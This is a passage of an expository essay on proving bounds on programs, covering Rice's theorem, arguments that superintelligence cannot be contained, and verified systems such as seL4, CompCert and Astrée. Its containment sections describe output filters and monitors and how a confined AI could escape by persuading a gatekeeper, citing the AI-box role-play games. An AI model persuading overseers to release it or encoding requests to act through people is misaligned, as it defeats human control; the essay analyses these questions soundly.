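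*Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte, 2026) describes a proof that the verifier's rules for arithmetic and branches are sound in versions up to Linux 7.1-rc1. The proof assumes that each register has at least one possible value, which is false on a path that the program can never take. Suppose the verifier has worked out from the binary digits that a register contains 15, but its range for that register is still 0 to 15. If the program then tested whether the value was at most 10, an older version would check only the range, so it would explore the impossible "yes" path. There it could compute a range with a minimum of 15 and a maximum of 10, which contains no values. It would then reset the range to cover every value a register can hold, and it might reject the program because of code that could never run.

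Faults of this kind persisted for more than three years. They didn't make approved programs unsafe, but in one case the networking software Cilium couldn't load valid programs after a restart, and an entire cluster of computers lost its connections. By comparison, when a compiler's sign analysis is inconclusive, the compiler just produces a slightly slower program. Vishwanathan and colleagues developed a quick test that recognizes impossible paths, and part of it is now in Linux.

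It can be hard to tell from a rejection what needs fixing. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) notes that the error message marks where the verifier stopped, which can be far from where the needed proof was lost.

### The function and the machine

The argument about the interpreter assumes that Python, the operating system and the processor work as described. WebAssembly's guarantee similarly assumes that the compiler correctly turns modules into machine instructions. The developers of Wasmtime, software that runs WebAssembly modules, are adding hardware-based checks to limit the damage if their compiler has a bug.

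A mathematical function has no physical effects, but a machine that calculates it takes time, draws power and gives off heat and radio waves. The forum post *Side-channels* distinguishes information that leaves a computation from information that enters it. Even if a program has no network connection, someone nearby with an accurate clock or a sensitive microphone may be able to learn about its computation, and the post describes this as very difficult to prevent.

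The author is much more confident about the other direction. If a program has no clock, no source of randomness and no network, and the machine calculates correctly, its result can depend only on its inputs. The author concludes that an AI trained under these conditions, on data unrelated to biology, couldn't learn any virology from its surroundings.

Commenters replied that a program can learn something about the machine it runs on by doing arithmetic. For example, a program that calculates the 47th Fibonacci number and gets a negative result can detect that it is using 32-bit integers. The programmer didn't intend to supply this information, although it is far less than a knowledge of virology.

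Hardware errors are another possible route. The author cites a range of 0.2 to 20 memory faults per billion device-hours, and estimates that training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took 1 to 3 million device-hours. Even at the top of both ranges, the whole training run would average 0.06 faults. This estimate covers only random faults, not ones that software causes deliberately, and one commenter pointed out that software has exploited weaknesses in processors and memory before. The author agreed that no machine is perfectly reliable but thought careful engineering would be enough.

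People can also carry information out. If someone posts the millionth Fibonacci number on a website, the program has still never opened a connection, and it has no influence over what they post because n completely determines the number. The interpreter, however, can run any program, so the number it returns could be anything, including a coded request to send an email. If the reader decodes the request and sends the email, the proof about the interpreter is still correct, but the program has affected the internet.

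## Programs that no general checker can decide

The Fibonacci program becomes much harder to bound if it also searches for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture. The conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes, as in 4 = 2 + 2 and 28 = 5 + 23. The new program prints Fibonacci numbers and tests one more even number on each pass through the loop. If it finds an exception, it prints −1.

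```
def fib_goldbach():
    a, b = 0, 1
    even = 4
    while True:
        print(a)
        if not sum_of_two_primes(even):
            print(-1)
        a, b = b, a+b
        even += 2
```

The function sum_of_two_primes tries every way of splitting the number in two, so each test finishes. The Fibonacci numbers are never negative, by the same invariant as before, so the program prints a negative number only if it reaches the line that prints −1. It reaches that line if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. Computers have tested every even number up to 4 × 10^18 without finding an exception, but nobody has proved that there are none. An interval checker would warn that the output might be −1, and nobody knows whether that warning is a false alarm.

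We can still prove other bounds on this program, such as that it never prints a number below −1 and that it contains no networking code. We can also impose the bound we couldn't prove by replacing the print function with one that turns negative numbers into 0. The program then never prints a negative number, whether or not Goldbach's conjecture is true.

### The halting problem

A program halts on an input if it eventually stops. The halting problem is to find an algorithm that takes any program and any input and correctly determines, in finite time, whether the program halts on that input. Such an algorithm would settle Goldbach's conjecture. We would write a program that tests 4, 6, 8 and so on and stops at the first that is not the sum of two primes, then use the algorithm to determine whether the program ever stops.

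Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such algorithm exists, and Alonzo Church reached an equivalent result independently. To see why, suppose that someone has written a function halts(p, x) that always returns the right answer for the program with text p and the input x. We can then write this:

```
def contrary(p):
    if halts(p, p):
        while True:
            pass
    return 0
```

The function `contrary` takes the text of a program and calls `halts` to check whether that program halts when given its own text as input. (A program can take its own text as input, as when a word counter counts the words in its own source file.) If the result is yes, `contrary` loops forever. Otherwise it returns 0.

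Suppose contrary runs on its own text. If halts returns "yes, it halts", contrary loops forever. If halts returns "no", contrary returns 0 and stops. Halts is wrong in both cases. We assumed only that halts is always right, so any function meant to do its job must give a wrong answer, or no answer, for at least one program.

### Rice's theorem

Many other questions about programs turn out to be the halting problem in disguise. Arbital's introduction shows this for the question of whether a program computes the Fibonacci sequence. Suppose that a function is_fib(p) always correctly determines whether the program p returns the nth Fibonacci number for every n. To find out whether some program M halts on an input x, we write another program:

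```
def proxy(n):
    M(x)
    return fib(n)
```

The program proxy runs M on x, ignores the result, and then returns the nth Fibonacci number. If M halts on x, proxy computes the Fibonacci sequence. If M doesn't halt on x, proxy never returns anything. Since is_fib is supposed to decide whether a program computes the Fibonacci sequence, we could find out whether M halts on x by giving it the text of proxy, without running proxy. This would solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so is_fib cannot exist.

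The same argument works if we replace fib with any program that has the property we are interested in, as long as a program that never returns anything lacks that property. "Never returns a negative number" doesn't meet this condition, because a program that never returns anything also never returns a negative number. In such cases, Arbital uses the opposite property. If the last line of proxy is "return -1", proxy returns a negative number exactly if M halts on x. A checker that could always tell whether a program ever returns a negative number would therefore solve the halting problem.

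In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice published a general theorem about program properties that depend only on which outputs a program returns for which inputs. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property.

### Questions that Rice's theorem leaves open

The theorem covers only input-output behaviour. A checker can tell whether a program has fewer than 100 lines, by counting them. It can also tell whether a program prints a negative number within its first million steps on a given input, by running it for that many steps.

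The theorem also concerns one algorithm that has to handle every program, so it doesn't prevent us from proving something about a single program, as we did for fib. It doesn't apply to fib_goldbach alone either. One of the two algorithms "answer yes" and "answer no" correctly determines whether fib_goldbach ever prints a negative number, although we don't know which. "Undecidable" describes a whole family of questions, so the Goldbach question is unsolved rather than undecidable.

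A checker that may abstain, as the eBPF verifier does, can be sound for every program. Rice's theorem implies that such a checker will always reject some programs that have the property, however much its designers improve it. Another procedure will eventually find any violation, such as a negative return value, by running the program for one step on the first input, then two steps on each of the first two inputs, and so on. If the program never returns a negative number, the procedure will run forever without confirming that.

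Finally, the theorem does not apply to properties that every program has. No program in the two-instruction register language can open a network connection, so a checker for network access can approve every program in that language without reading it. Designers can therefore avoid the theorem's limit by building a language or an interpreter so that every program has the desired property.

### Finite memory and fixed proof systems

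The halting problem is decidable in principle for a real computer because its memory is finite. A machine with n bits of memory, including the bits that record its place in the program, has 2^n possible states. If it receives no new input, each state determines the next, so once a state recurs the machine repeats the same cycle forever. Within 2^n steps it must either stop or repeat a state. A checker can therefore determine everything the machine will ever do by running it for that many steps.

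A machine with 300 bits of memory, enough for 37 letters of text, has about 2 × 10^90 states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so no checker would have time to go through them all. The checker would need only about twice the machine's memory, to hold a copy of the machine and a counter of the same size. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) overstate this requirement in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, where they conclude that checking any computer requires a much bigger one. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) writes in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that the problem becomes undecidable again, by Trakhtenbrot's theorem, if one algorithm has to cover finite machines of every size.

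There are also specific programs that a given proof system cannot settle. One such system is standard set theory, in which mathematicians can write nearly all of their proofs. Instead of testing even numbers, our program could go through every possible proof in set theory, one per pass, and print −1 if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. Nearly all mathematicians believe that set theory is consistent, meaning that it contains no such proof. If they are right, the program never prints a negative number. But by a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931, a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency, so set theory cannot prove this bound. A stronger system can, but the same construction gives a program that that system cannot settle.

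### The argument that superintelligence cannot be contained

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply these results to a hypothetical machine far more intelligent than any person. They model it as a program R that takes the state of the world, D, as input and acts on the world through its output. They suppose that a function Harm(R, D) always correctly determines whether running R on D will harm people. They then construct a program that runs an arbitrary program T on an arbitrary input I and afterwards harms people. This is the proxy program with harm in place of Fibonacci numbers. It does harm if and only if T halts on I, so Harm would solve the halting problem and therefore cannot exist.

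That proof is about arbitrary programs. To extend it to superintelligent machines, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a machine can run any program on any input, and that it has at least one operation that harms people. They conclude that no algorithm can solve the containment problem. They call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm, and allows it to act otherwise. A strategy that also blocks some harmless actions doesn't meet this definition, so they have ruled out a strategy that is both sound and complete, but not one that is only sound.

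They acknowledge that approximate methods exist, but expect even the best to have a small, positive error rate in deciding whether a machine is harmful. With a sound checker, all the errors can be refusals of harmless actions. They also state that anything that solves the harm problem has to simulate the program in isolation, but the proofs about the 10^100th Fibonacci number required no simulation.

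They argue that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, and that a superintelligent machine would use a Turing-complete language, one that can express any computation. But Python is also Turing-complete, and we easily proved things about fib. Their stronger reason is that the machine's input would be the state of the world, and nobody has an exact description of the world, or of harm, to use in a proof.

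Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate how hard the problem is by comparing it to finding busy beavers, the very small programs that write the most symbols before they stop. In 2021 nobody had settled the case of machines with five internal states. The best one known ran for 47,176,870 steps, and researchers believed that about 40 others would never stop but couldn't prove it. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled all the remaining machines and checked the proof by computer, confirming that no other five-state machine that stops runs for longer. People can settle very hard cases one at a time, but no single method will work for machines of every size.

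### Particular programs and the burden of proof

Jaime Sevilla and John Burden made a similar point in their reply for CSER. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people could still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Engineers want to know about particular programs, and they can write those programs to be easier to check. In response to the assumption that a superintelligent machine can run any program, Sevilla and Burden suggest building it so that it doesn't run arbitrary subroutines. They also note that a person with pencil and paper can carry out any program, but what people choose to calculate still follows some logic. They add that an AI system may be very hard to predict in practice, even if nothing in computability theory prevents it.

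Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept most of this reply. They note that manufacturers make reliable calculators even though no algorithm can tell for every program whether it will behave like a calculator. But they argue that anyone who claims an AI system is safe has to prove it, and that strictly speaking this is possible only for systems that cannot run every program. They think a highly intelligent system would plausibly be able to run any program, and they cite work by Dale Schuurmans showing that large language models with an external memory can do so. Builders would then have to show that a system can be highly intelligent without this ability, and Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum know of no promising way to do that. Kuhn repeats the argument more briefly in *Taming the Fire of Intelligence*. One reader replied there that most people working on AI alignment had long since given up on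 guarantees.

The register interpreter is a counterexample to part of this argument. It can run any program, but it never opens a network connection or makes a register negative. The ability to run any program makes a forbidden action undecidable only if the system can also perform that action and the program it is running controls when. Suppose we add a "send" instruction to the register language. No algorithm can then tell, for every program, whether the interpreter will send a message while running it. If we leave the instruction out, or have a monitor block it every time, the interpreter never sends a message. Alfonseca and colleagues rely on this kind of confinement in their own proof, where they assume that the arbitrary program T harms nobody while it runs, because it has no connection to the outside world.

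Confinement doesn't stop people from acting on what a system tells them, as with the coded request to send an email. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) describes five role-playing experiments in which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined AI and tried to persuade a human gatekeeper, over chat, to let him out. He succeeded three times. A handful of games between people is weak evidence of how often persuasion would work, but these games show that a gatekeeper can be persuaded through text alone.

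For harm of this kind, the burden of proof falls on the builders, as Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue. However, they wouldn't meet that burden by proving that a system cannot run every program. A program that only prints one fixed message can't run other programs, but the message could be instructions for making a poison.

### Time limits

Fox disputes that Rice's theorem applies to containment. He defines a trait as any set of programs, and calls it semantic if, for every program it includes, it also includes every other program that computes the same function, and syntactic otherwise. "Never returns a negative number" is semantic, whereas "has fewer than 100 lines" is syntactic, because anyone can pad a short program with blank lines without changing the function it computes. Fox proves a version of Rice's theorem for traits, in which every semantic trait is undecidable unless all programs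 have it or none do. The theorem doesn't cover syntactic traits.

Any requirement to finish within a certain time is syntactic, because a programmer can add delays without changing the results. Fox conjectures that intelligence and morality involve such a requirement. He wouldn't call ChatGPT intelligent if it took a year to answer each query, or an autonomous bus moral if it almost always deliberated until it was too late to act. He also argues that containment is syntactic, because a program that writes a secret in its memory and erases it before returning a harmless answer is less well contained than one that returns the same answers without ever writing the secret. Fox concludes that Rice's theorem doesn't settle whether these traits are decidable.

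This conclusion depends on how we define intelligence, morality and containment, and it is weaker than it may appear. Fox himself proves that some syntactic traits are undecidable. A simple example is "has an even number of lines and never returns a negative number". A checker for this trait could decide whether any program ever returns a negative number, since we could add a blank line to programs with an odd number of lines.

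Time limits don't necessarily help either. This version of the Goldbach program finishes for every n:

```
def fib_or_minus_one(n):
    if sum_of_two_primes(2*n + 4):
        return fib(n)
    return -1
```

It returns a negative number for some n exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is false. We can build a similar program for the halting problem. Given n, it simulates a program M on input x for n steps, then returns −1 if M has halted by then and 0 if it hasn't. We can calculate in advance how long this will take for each n. The simulating program returns a negative number for some n exactly if M halts on x, so no algorithm can decide for every M whether it ever does. If it returned a secret in place of −1, the same construction would suggest that Fox's containment trait is undecidable, as Fox expects.

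### AI systems composed of proven parts

Melo and colleagues also begin with an impossibility proof. They assume a judge function that takes an input and an output and returns whether the output is acceptable. No verifier can determine for every AI system whether the judge function would accept all of its outputs, because someone could build a system that contains a copy of the verifier and does the opposite of what the verifier predicts. They propose starting with a finite set of components and operations that have the desired property and combining them only in ways that preserve it, as in a proof by invariant. This yields infinitely many systems with the property without requiring a general verifier.

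The main example of such a property is halting. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of simple operations, such as addition and multiplication, so it always halts, as does any finite stack of its layers. If the input is always L bits long, a checker could in principle run the network on all 2^L inputs and give each output to the judge.

Melo and colleagues also claim that other properties are decidable for systems that always halt, and the title of the journal version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), repeats the claim. It is true if there are only finitely many possible inputs. The function fib_or_minus_one always halts, but it accepts numbers of any size, so testing it on every input would never finish. Even with finitely many inputs, testing may take too long. Melo and colleagues give 2^80 as an example of a tractable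 number of steps, but a machine performing a billion steps a second would need 38 million years to complete them.

Melo and colleagues also describe a less demanding method that doesn't verify the network. A filter gives each output to the judge and, if the judge rejects it, substitutes a dummy output that the judge is known to accept. We did this to fib_goldbach when we replaced negative numbers with 0. Melo and colleagues require the network to halt so that there is always an output to judge. Halting isn't necessary for a safety property, because a system that never produces an output never produces an unacceptable one. The filter needs a judge that is correct and always finishes, and Melo and colleagues regard defining the judge as the main practical difficulty. For example, a test for whether advice will harm anyone is harder to write than a test for whether a number is negative.

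A program that calls the network repeatedly can also lose the guarantee. A language model produces text one piece at a time and might never produce the marker that ends its answer, so developers impose a maximum length. If an outer program keeps feeding the model's answers back to it, the whole system might run forever even though each call finishes. The judge has also assessed each answer only on its own, and a series of acceptable answers may have an unacceptable result. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a set number of steps. The system would then always halt, but the judge would still have to assess the series as a whole.

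### Accurate checkers that people trust

If `halts` may also return "don't know", it can avoid giving a wrong answer about `contrary`. When it returns "don't know", `contrary` returns 0 and stops. Anyone who knows that `halts` never gives a wrong answer can therefore work out that `contrary` stops on its own text, although `halts` can never return that answer.

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, use this observation to prove that no system can be safe, trusted and an artificial general intelligence (AGI) at once. They call a system safe if it makes no false claims, though it may abstain, and trusted if people assume that it is safe. A system counts as AGI if it has at least some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution. The proof uses a program that asks the system whether the program itself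 always stops. If the system answers yes, the program loops forever; otherwise it stops. A safe system can never answer yes, so the program stops. People who trust the system can prove this, but the system can't give that answer, so it isn't AGI.

"Safe" here means only that everything the system claims is true, so a system that helped someone build a weapon could qualify. The version for a 2026 conference, *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, uses "accurate" instead of "safe" and "human-level reasoning" instead of "AGI". It also extends the theorem to checkers that look for harmful behaviour. If such a checker is accurate and trusted, always finishes, and does nothing harmful itself, there is a program that people can prove harmless but the checker cannot.

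Time limits don't remove the problem. For any limit T, there is a program for which the checker must either run for nearly T steps or return "don't know", even though people who trust the checker can easily prove that the program won't stop within T steps. A new version of the checker could handle this program, but another program would defeat the new version.

Under Panigrahy and Sharan's definition, a single problem of this sort disqualifies a system from human-level reasoning, though they acknowledge that the system might still solve a vast number of other problems. The definition also sets a stricter standard for the system than for people. Suppose a program waits for Alice to declare whether it will stop, loops forever if she answers yes, and stops otherwise. If Alice is always accurate, everyone who trusts her can prove that the program stops, but she can't say so without being wrong.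 The theorem limits what an AI system can certify about programs that refer to it, but it doesn't prevent us from proving bounds on the system itself.

### Computational irreducibility

In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) appeals to Rice's theorem and to computational irreducibility, a term from the physicist Stephen Wolfram. A computation is irreducible if no method can find its result with less work than running it. Finding the last digit of the nth Fibonacci number is reducible, because the last digits repeat every 60 numbers.

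One of Wolfram's favourite examples is Rule 30, which works on a row of black and white cells. At each step, a cell's new colour depends on its old colour and those of its two neighbours. If the row starts with a single black cell, the colours in the middle soon look random, and nobody knows a quick way to find the colour of the centre cell after a billion steps. But black can spread by at most one cell in each direction per step, because a white cell with two white neighbours stays white. So we know, without running the rule, that after a billion steps every cell more than a billion places from the centre is still white. This would remain true even if someone proved the pattern irreducible, meaning that no shortcut can predict it in full.

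Yampolskiy himself cites a result of this kind. The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld found that some irreducible systems become predictable when described more coarsely. They built simpler systems that reproduce the large-scale behaviour without the small-scale details.

He also quotes a claim by Iyad Rahwan and Manuel Cebrian that Turing and Church showed that we can't ensure an algorithm has certain properties without running it. The proofs about fib are counterexamples. Running a program often isn't enough either, since fib_goldbach could run for a trillion years without printing −1 and we still wouldn't know that it never will.

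Yampolskiy defines unpredictability as our inability to predict precisely and consistently which actions an intelligent system will take. He concludes that unpredictability makes completely safe AI impossible, although he thinks we can still make AI safer. His conclusion depends on the further assumption that nobody can prove a sufficient bound on a system's actions without predicting them exactly. Neither Rice's theorem nor computational irreducibility establishes that assumption.

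## Verified operating systems, compilers and flight software

Every program we have bounded so far fits on a page. Engineers have used the same methods, invariants and over-approximation, on programs thousands of times longer. Well-documented examples are the operating-system kernel seL4, the compiler CompCert, and the flight-control software of Airbus airliners, which Airbus checks with the analyser Astrée. Researchers have also looked for bugs in verified software, and their results provide evidence of where these guarantees fail in practice.

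### The seL4 kernel

seL4 is a microkernel, which does only basic jobs, such as managing memory and passing messages between programs, and leaves things like device drivers to ordinary programs. It consists of 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, which are processor instructions written by hand. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, presented what they believed was the first proof that a complete general-purpose kernel does what its specification says.

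The theorem is that the C code refines an abstract specification, meaning the specification allows everything the code can do. For example, the scheduler decides which program runs next. The abstract specification lets it pick any program that is ready to run, or none. A more detailed "executable" specification makes it search in order of priority, and the C code implements that search with pointers and lists. The abstract specification therefore over-approximates the C code, as Heizmann's test program did the Fibonacci program.

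To prove refinement, the team defined when a state of the C code corresponds to a state of the specification. They then showed that for every step the code can take, the specification allows a step that leads to corresponding states again. This correspondence is an invariant relating the two programs. The proof lets user programs make any change to memory they have access to, so it covers malicious programs too. If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel therefore never crashes, follows a null pointer or gets stuck in an infinite loop.

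About 80 per cent of the properties that Klein and colleagues proved concern preserving more than 150 invariants. One is that in certain lists, where each item points to both its neighbours, the pointers agree. Adding an item briefly breaks this invariant, because one pointer has to change before the other. The team also had to show that no other code in the kernel accidentally damages the lists, whereas in fib we had only one step to check.

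Trustworthy Systems, the group behind the seL4 kernel, counts 7,500 verified lines of C and 200,000 lines of proof, or about 27 lines of proof for each line of code. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20 person-years, of which 9 went into general tools and libraries and 11 into seL4 itself. Klein and colleagues expected a similar proof for a new kernel to take 6 person-years.

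Testing and ordinary use revealed 16 defects in the C code before verification began in earnest, and the proof revealed another 144. Many were simple mistakes. For example, the interrupt controller returns 255 when no interrupt is waiting, but in one place the code compared the result with 0. The specification and the design also had about 150 errors each, according to slides from NICTA (2009), the research institute where the team worked.

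### What the seL4 proof assumes

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the trusted base.

| Part of the system | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Assembly code | About 340 lines, on ARM processors, are correct |
| Hardware | It works as the formal model describes, and nobody has tampered with it |
| Caches and address translation | The kernel manages them correctly, with no side effects on its own behaviour |
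| Boot code | About 1,200 lines load the kernel and leave it in a correct initial state |
| Virtual memory | The team identified every condition needed for the kernel's own memory accesses to behave normally |
| Devices that write to memory directly | There are none, or they never overwrite the kernel |
| Side channels (for secrecy only) | The model includes every channel through which information can leak |

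The developers know that the last assumption is false because the model leaves out timing, so their secrecy theorem covers only the channels in the model. In 2009 the team also had to trust the C compiler. On some processors they no longer have to, because an automatic tool checks that the machine code matches the C code.

The seL4 project reports that in more than 15 years of testing and use, nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in the verified code, while people have found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the boot code. A functional-correctness defect is a departure from the specification, so the result doesn't rule out behavior that the specification requires but users don't want.

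The security theorems also depend on the system's configuration. The kernel prevents a program from changing data without authorization, but if a builder gives the Fibonacci program access to the network driver, that program is authorized to send data. The project has a separate proof for a tool that configures the system to match a description of who may access what, but someone still has to write that description.

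### What CompCert preserves

CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof. According to CompCert's *Context and motivations*, the proof shows that whenever CompCert compiles any source program without reporting an error, the observable behaviour of the generated code is one of the possible behaviours of the source program. Observable behaviour includes whether the program stops, whether it stops with an error, and all its input and output. A proof that every possible behaviour of the C code satisfies a specification of observable behaviour therefore also holds for the assembly code that CompCert generates.

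A program with a mistake in its source can still give wrong answers after a correct compilation. CompCert gives a definite result for a signed addition that overflows, although the C standard doesn't, and a 32-bit C version of the Fibonacci loop would still return a negative number for n = 47. The theorem also doesn't cover running time or memory, so it doesn't guarantee that the compiled program keeps a property such as "prints an answer within ten seconds".

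The compiler may also refuse to compile a program. Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, uses this option when assigning variables to registers, the processor's small set of fast storage slots. Two variables can't share a register if the program needs both values at once. Checking an assignment is easier than finding a good one, so an unverified program finds the assignment and a small verified program checks it, stopping compilation if the check fails.

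CompCert took about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines of Coq, a language for writing programs and proofs. About three quarters of those lines are the correctness proof. In Leroy's small set of benchmarks, programs compiled with CompCert ran on average 12 per cent slower than those compiled with the widely used compiler GCC at its second optimization level. *Verifying a compiler* (Leroy, 2011) reports that the totals had grown to 4 person-years and 50,000 lines.

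Leroy lists what users still have to trust: the formal descriptions of C and of the processor's instructions, the unverified parts of the compiler, the tools that turned CompCert itself into a working program, and Coq. He thinks the descriptions are perhaps the most delicate of these, because no proof can show that they match the official standards and what programmers expect.

### Testing a verified compiler

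Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested C compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs that have only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. A compiler whose result differed from the rest was probably wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs to 11 compiler teams. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

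Researchers found six wrong-code bugs in CompCert's unverified front end, which reads the source text and simplifies it. One affected a function that tests whether −1 is less than or equal to a value that can only be 0 or 1. The answer is always yes, but the compiled function returned no. Two other bugs came from the description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted the limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. CompCert therefore generated instructions with numbers that were too large, and the assembler, the next tool in the chain, rejected them.

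CompCert's verified middle part, which does the optimizing, had none of the bugs that Yang and colleagues found in the same part of every other compiler they tested. By early 2011 CompCert's developers had extended the proof to cover more of the front end, and the testing tool Csmith could no longer find any wrong-code bugs after about six years of processor time. This is better evidence than most clean test runs, because Csmith found such bugs in each commercial compiler within hours.

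Later tests found another kind of failure. A commenter who had worked on CompCert, replying to Regehr's blog post *Trust, But Verify*, wrote that Csmith had exposed missing cases in which the compiler stopped with an internal error. These bugs don't violate the theorem, because the compiler produced no code.

### Astrée and Airbus flight software

People wrote the seL4 and CompCert proofs line by line, whereas Astrée finds its invariants automatically by abstract interpretation, as the interval analysis did for the Fibonacci loop. Astrée proves only that a C program has no run-time errors, such as dividing by zero, using an out-of-range array index, or computing a number too large to store. This specification comes mostly from the rules of C, so nobody has to write it for each program. It doesn't cover whether the program steers an aeroplane correctly.

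In November 2003, Astrée proved that the main flight-control program of the Airbus A340 had no run-time errors, according to École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*. The program had 132,000 lines, and the analysis took 80 minutes on an ordinary PC and gave no false alarms. The IEEE Control Systems Society (2019) reports the same result for the flight-control code of the larger A380, where the analysis took 14 hours.

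False alarms are a serious problem in programs of this size. An analyser that gives one false alarm for every hundred risky operations will give a thousand in a program with 100,000 such operations, and someone has to investigate each one. Astrée's developers avoided this by specializing it for control software that repeats one loop and doesn't use recursion or request extra memory while running. ANR's *INS*, a page from the French research agency that funded some of the work, describes software whose parts run asynchronously as much harder to analyse.

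Digital filters, which smooth signals from sensors, show what the specialization involves. In one of the École Normale Supérieure's examples, each new output is 1.5 times the last output, minus 0.7 times the one before, plus terms that depend on the input. If the last two outputs can each range from −100 to 100, interval arithmetic allows the first two terms to add up to 220. The computed range keeps growing on every pass, so the analyser has to warn of an overflow.

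The real outputs stay small because consecutive outputs are related. Call the last two outputs s and t, with s the more recent, and consider s² − 1.5st + 0.7t². If there is no input, the next output is 1.5s − 0.7t. Putting 1.5s − 0.7t in place of s, and s in place of t, gives:

(1.5s − 0.7t)² − 1.5s(1.5s − 0.7t) + 0.7s² = 0.7(s² − 1.5st + 0.7t²)

Each step multiplies the expression by 0.7, just as each step of the Fibonacci loop multiplied b² − ab − a² by −1. New input can add only a limited amount at each step, so neither the expression nor the outputs can grow forever. Astrée looks for bounds on expressions of this kind, allowing for rounding, and finds that the output in this example stays between −1,327.05 and 1,327.05.

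### Removing 467 alarms

Even a specialized analyser usually raises alarms on its first run. In *Astrée*, Delmas and Souyris, two engineers at Airbus, describe a control program of about 200,000 lines. Each analysis took about six hours, and the first produced 467 alarms.

The engineers traced alarms backwards through the program until they found a place where a range suddenly grew. Several alarms led to the same piece of code, which the program used in many places. For an input between about −5,000 and 6,700, Astrée computed a range for the result that was around 200 times as wide. After a second use of the code, the range covered every number the machine could store. The engineers copied the code into a tiny test program and sent it to Astrée's developers, who found that the analyser was widening too often and added an option to reduce the frequency. With widening half as frequent, all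 the alarms related to that code disappeared, leaving 327. The engineers then turned to the next group of alarms, which were for possible divisions by zero in an interpolation function. They report that Astrée has enough options for users to bring the number of alarms down to zero.

All the alarms have to be eliminated, because one can hide another. Suppose an array has four cells, and the program writes to cell i, where i could be anything from 0 to 10. Astrée warns about that line, then continues as if i had been at most 3, since C doesn't define what happens otherwise. On a real machine, a write outside the array might set another variable to 0, and a later line might divide by it, but Astrée gives no warning about the later line.

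The engineers also had to describe everything outside the program. They told Astrée the range of each input, set a limit of 3.6 million passes through the main loop, and replaced the sine and cosine functions with a statement that the result is between −1 and 1. If a sensor delivers a value outside its declared range, the proof doesn't cover that flight.

### Bugs in verified distributed systems

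*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) examined three systems that run on several computers and keep their data consistent by exchanging messages. All three had machine-checked proofs. By testing the systems and reading their code, the researchers found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results to clients.

Of the sixteen bugs found in the three research systems, eleven were in the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network, the disk and the operating system. Three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. None were in the protocols for keeping the data consistent, which are notoriously hard to get right and were the main subject of the proofs. Three systems are a small sample, but the bugs in CompCert and the defects around seL4 were in the same kinds of places.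 This suggests that testers of verified software should concentrate on the specifications, the verification tools and the unverified code around the verified part.

### Designing software for proof

The seL4 team developed the kernel and its correctness proof together, and changed the design when a proof would have been too hard. They first wrote a prototype in Haskell, which they could translate automatically into the proof system, and then rewrote it by hand in C. They moved device drivers out of the kernel. They kept interrupts off during most kernel execution so that other code can't run while an invariant is temporarily broken. They also avoided some features of C, such as `goto`.

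These restrictions slowed seL4 only slightly. Sending a message took 224 processor cycles, compared with 206 for a similar kernel with hand-written assembly code, although the 2009 proof did not yet cover the fast version of seL4's message code. Klein and colleagues thought designing for proof often improved the kernel, because it pushed them towards simple solutions.

A proof also adds a lot of work to some changes. Adding a system call that combined several existing ones took a day to design and write and less than a week to prove. Adding a new kind of single-use permission changed less than 5 per cent of the code but took about a person-year to prove, because it broke invariants that other parts of the kernel relied on.

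Each program also had requirements that could be stated exactly. A kernel has a fixed list of calls, a compiler should preserve the meaning of the code it translates, and flight software should not divide by zero. Unlike "never harms anyone", these requirements refer only to the states of a computer, which a mathematician can describe completely.

### Proofs written by AI systems

Most software has no proofs mainly because they take so much work to write. In 2007 Delmas and Souyris thought that proving a complete program by hand was still beyond ordinary software engineers. Language models can now do part of this work. A model may write a plausible but invalid proof, but the proof checker rejects it, just as CompCert rejects a bad register assignment from its unverified helper.

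Bursuc and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, collected 12,504 formal specifications and had language models write programs and prove that they met the specifications. The models succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, a language whose tools fill in many routine proof steps, and on 27 per cent in Lean, where the model has to write more of the proof itself. On the narrower task of proving existing Dafny programs correct, the success rate rose from 68 to 96 per cent in about a year. Newer models probably do better. But most of the tasks are short, self-contained programs, so the results don't show how well a model would handle 150 invariants that depend on one another.

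If models could handle those too, they would save years of work. seL4's abstract specification took about four person-months to write, while the proof took 20 person-years. Verified software would also be easier to change, since a model could repair the invariants broken by each change. Some researchers hope to use AI-written proofs to make AI systems safe.

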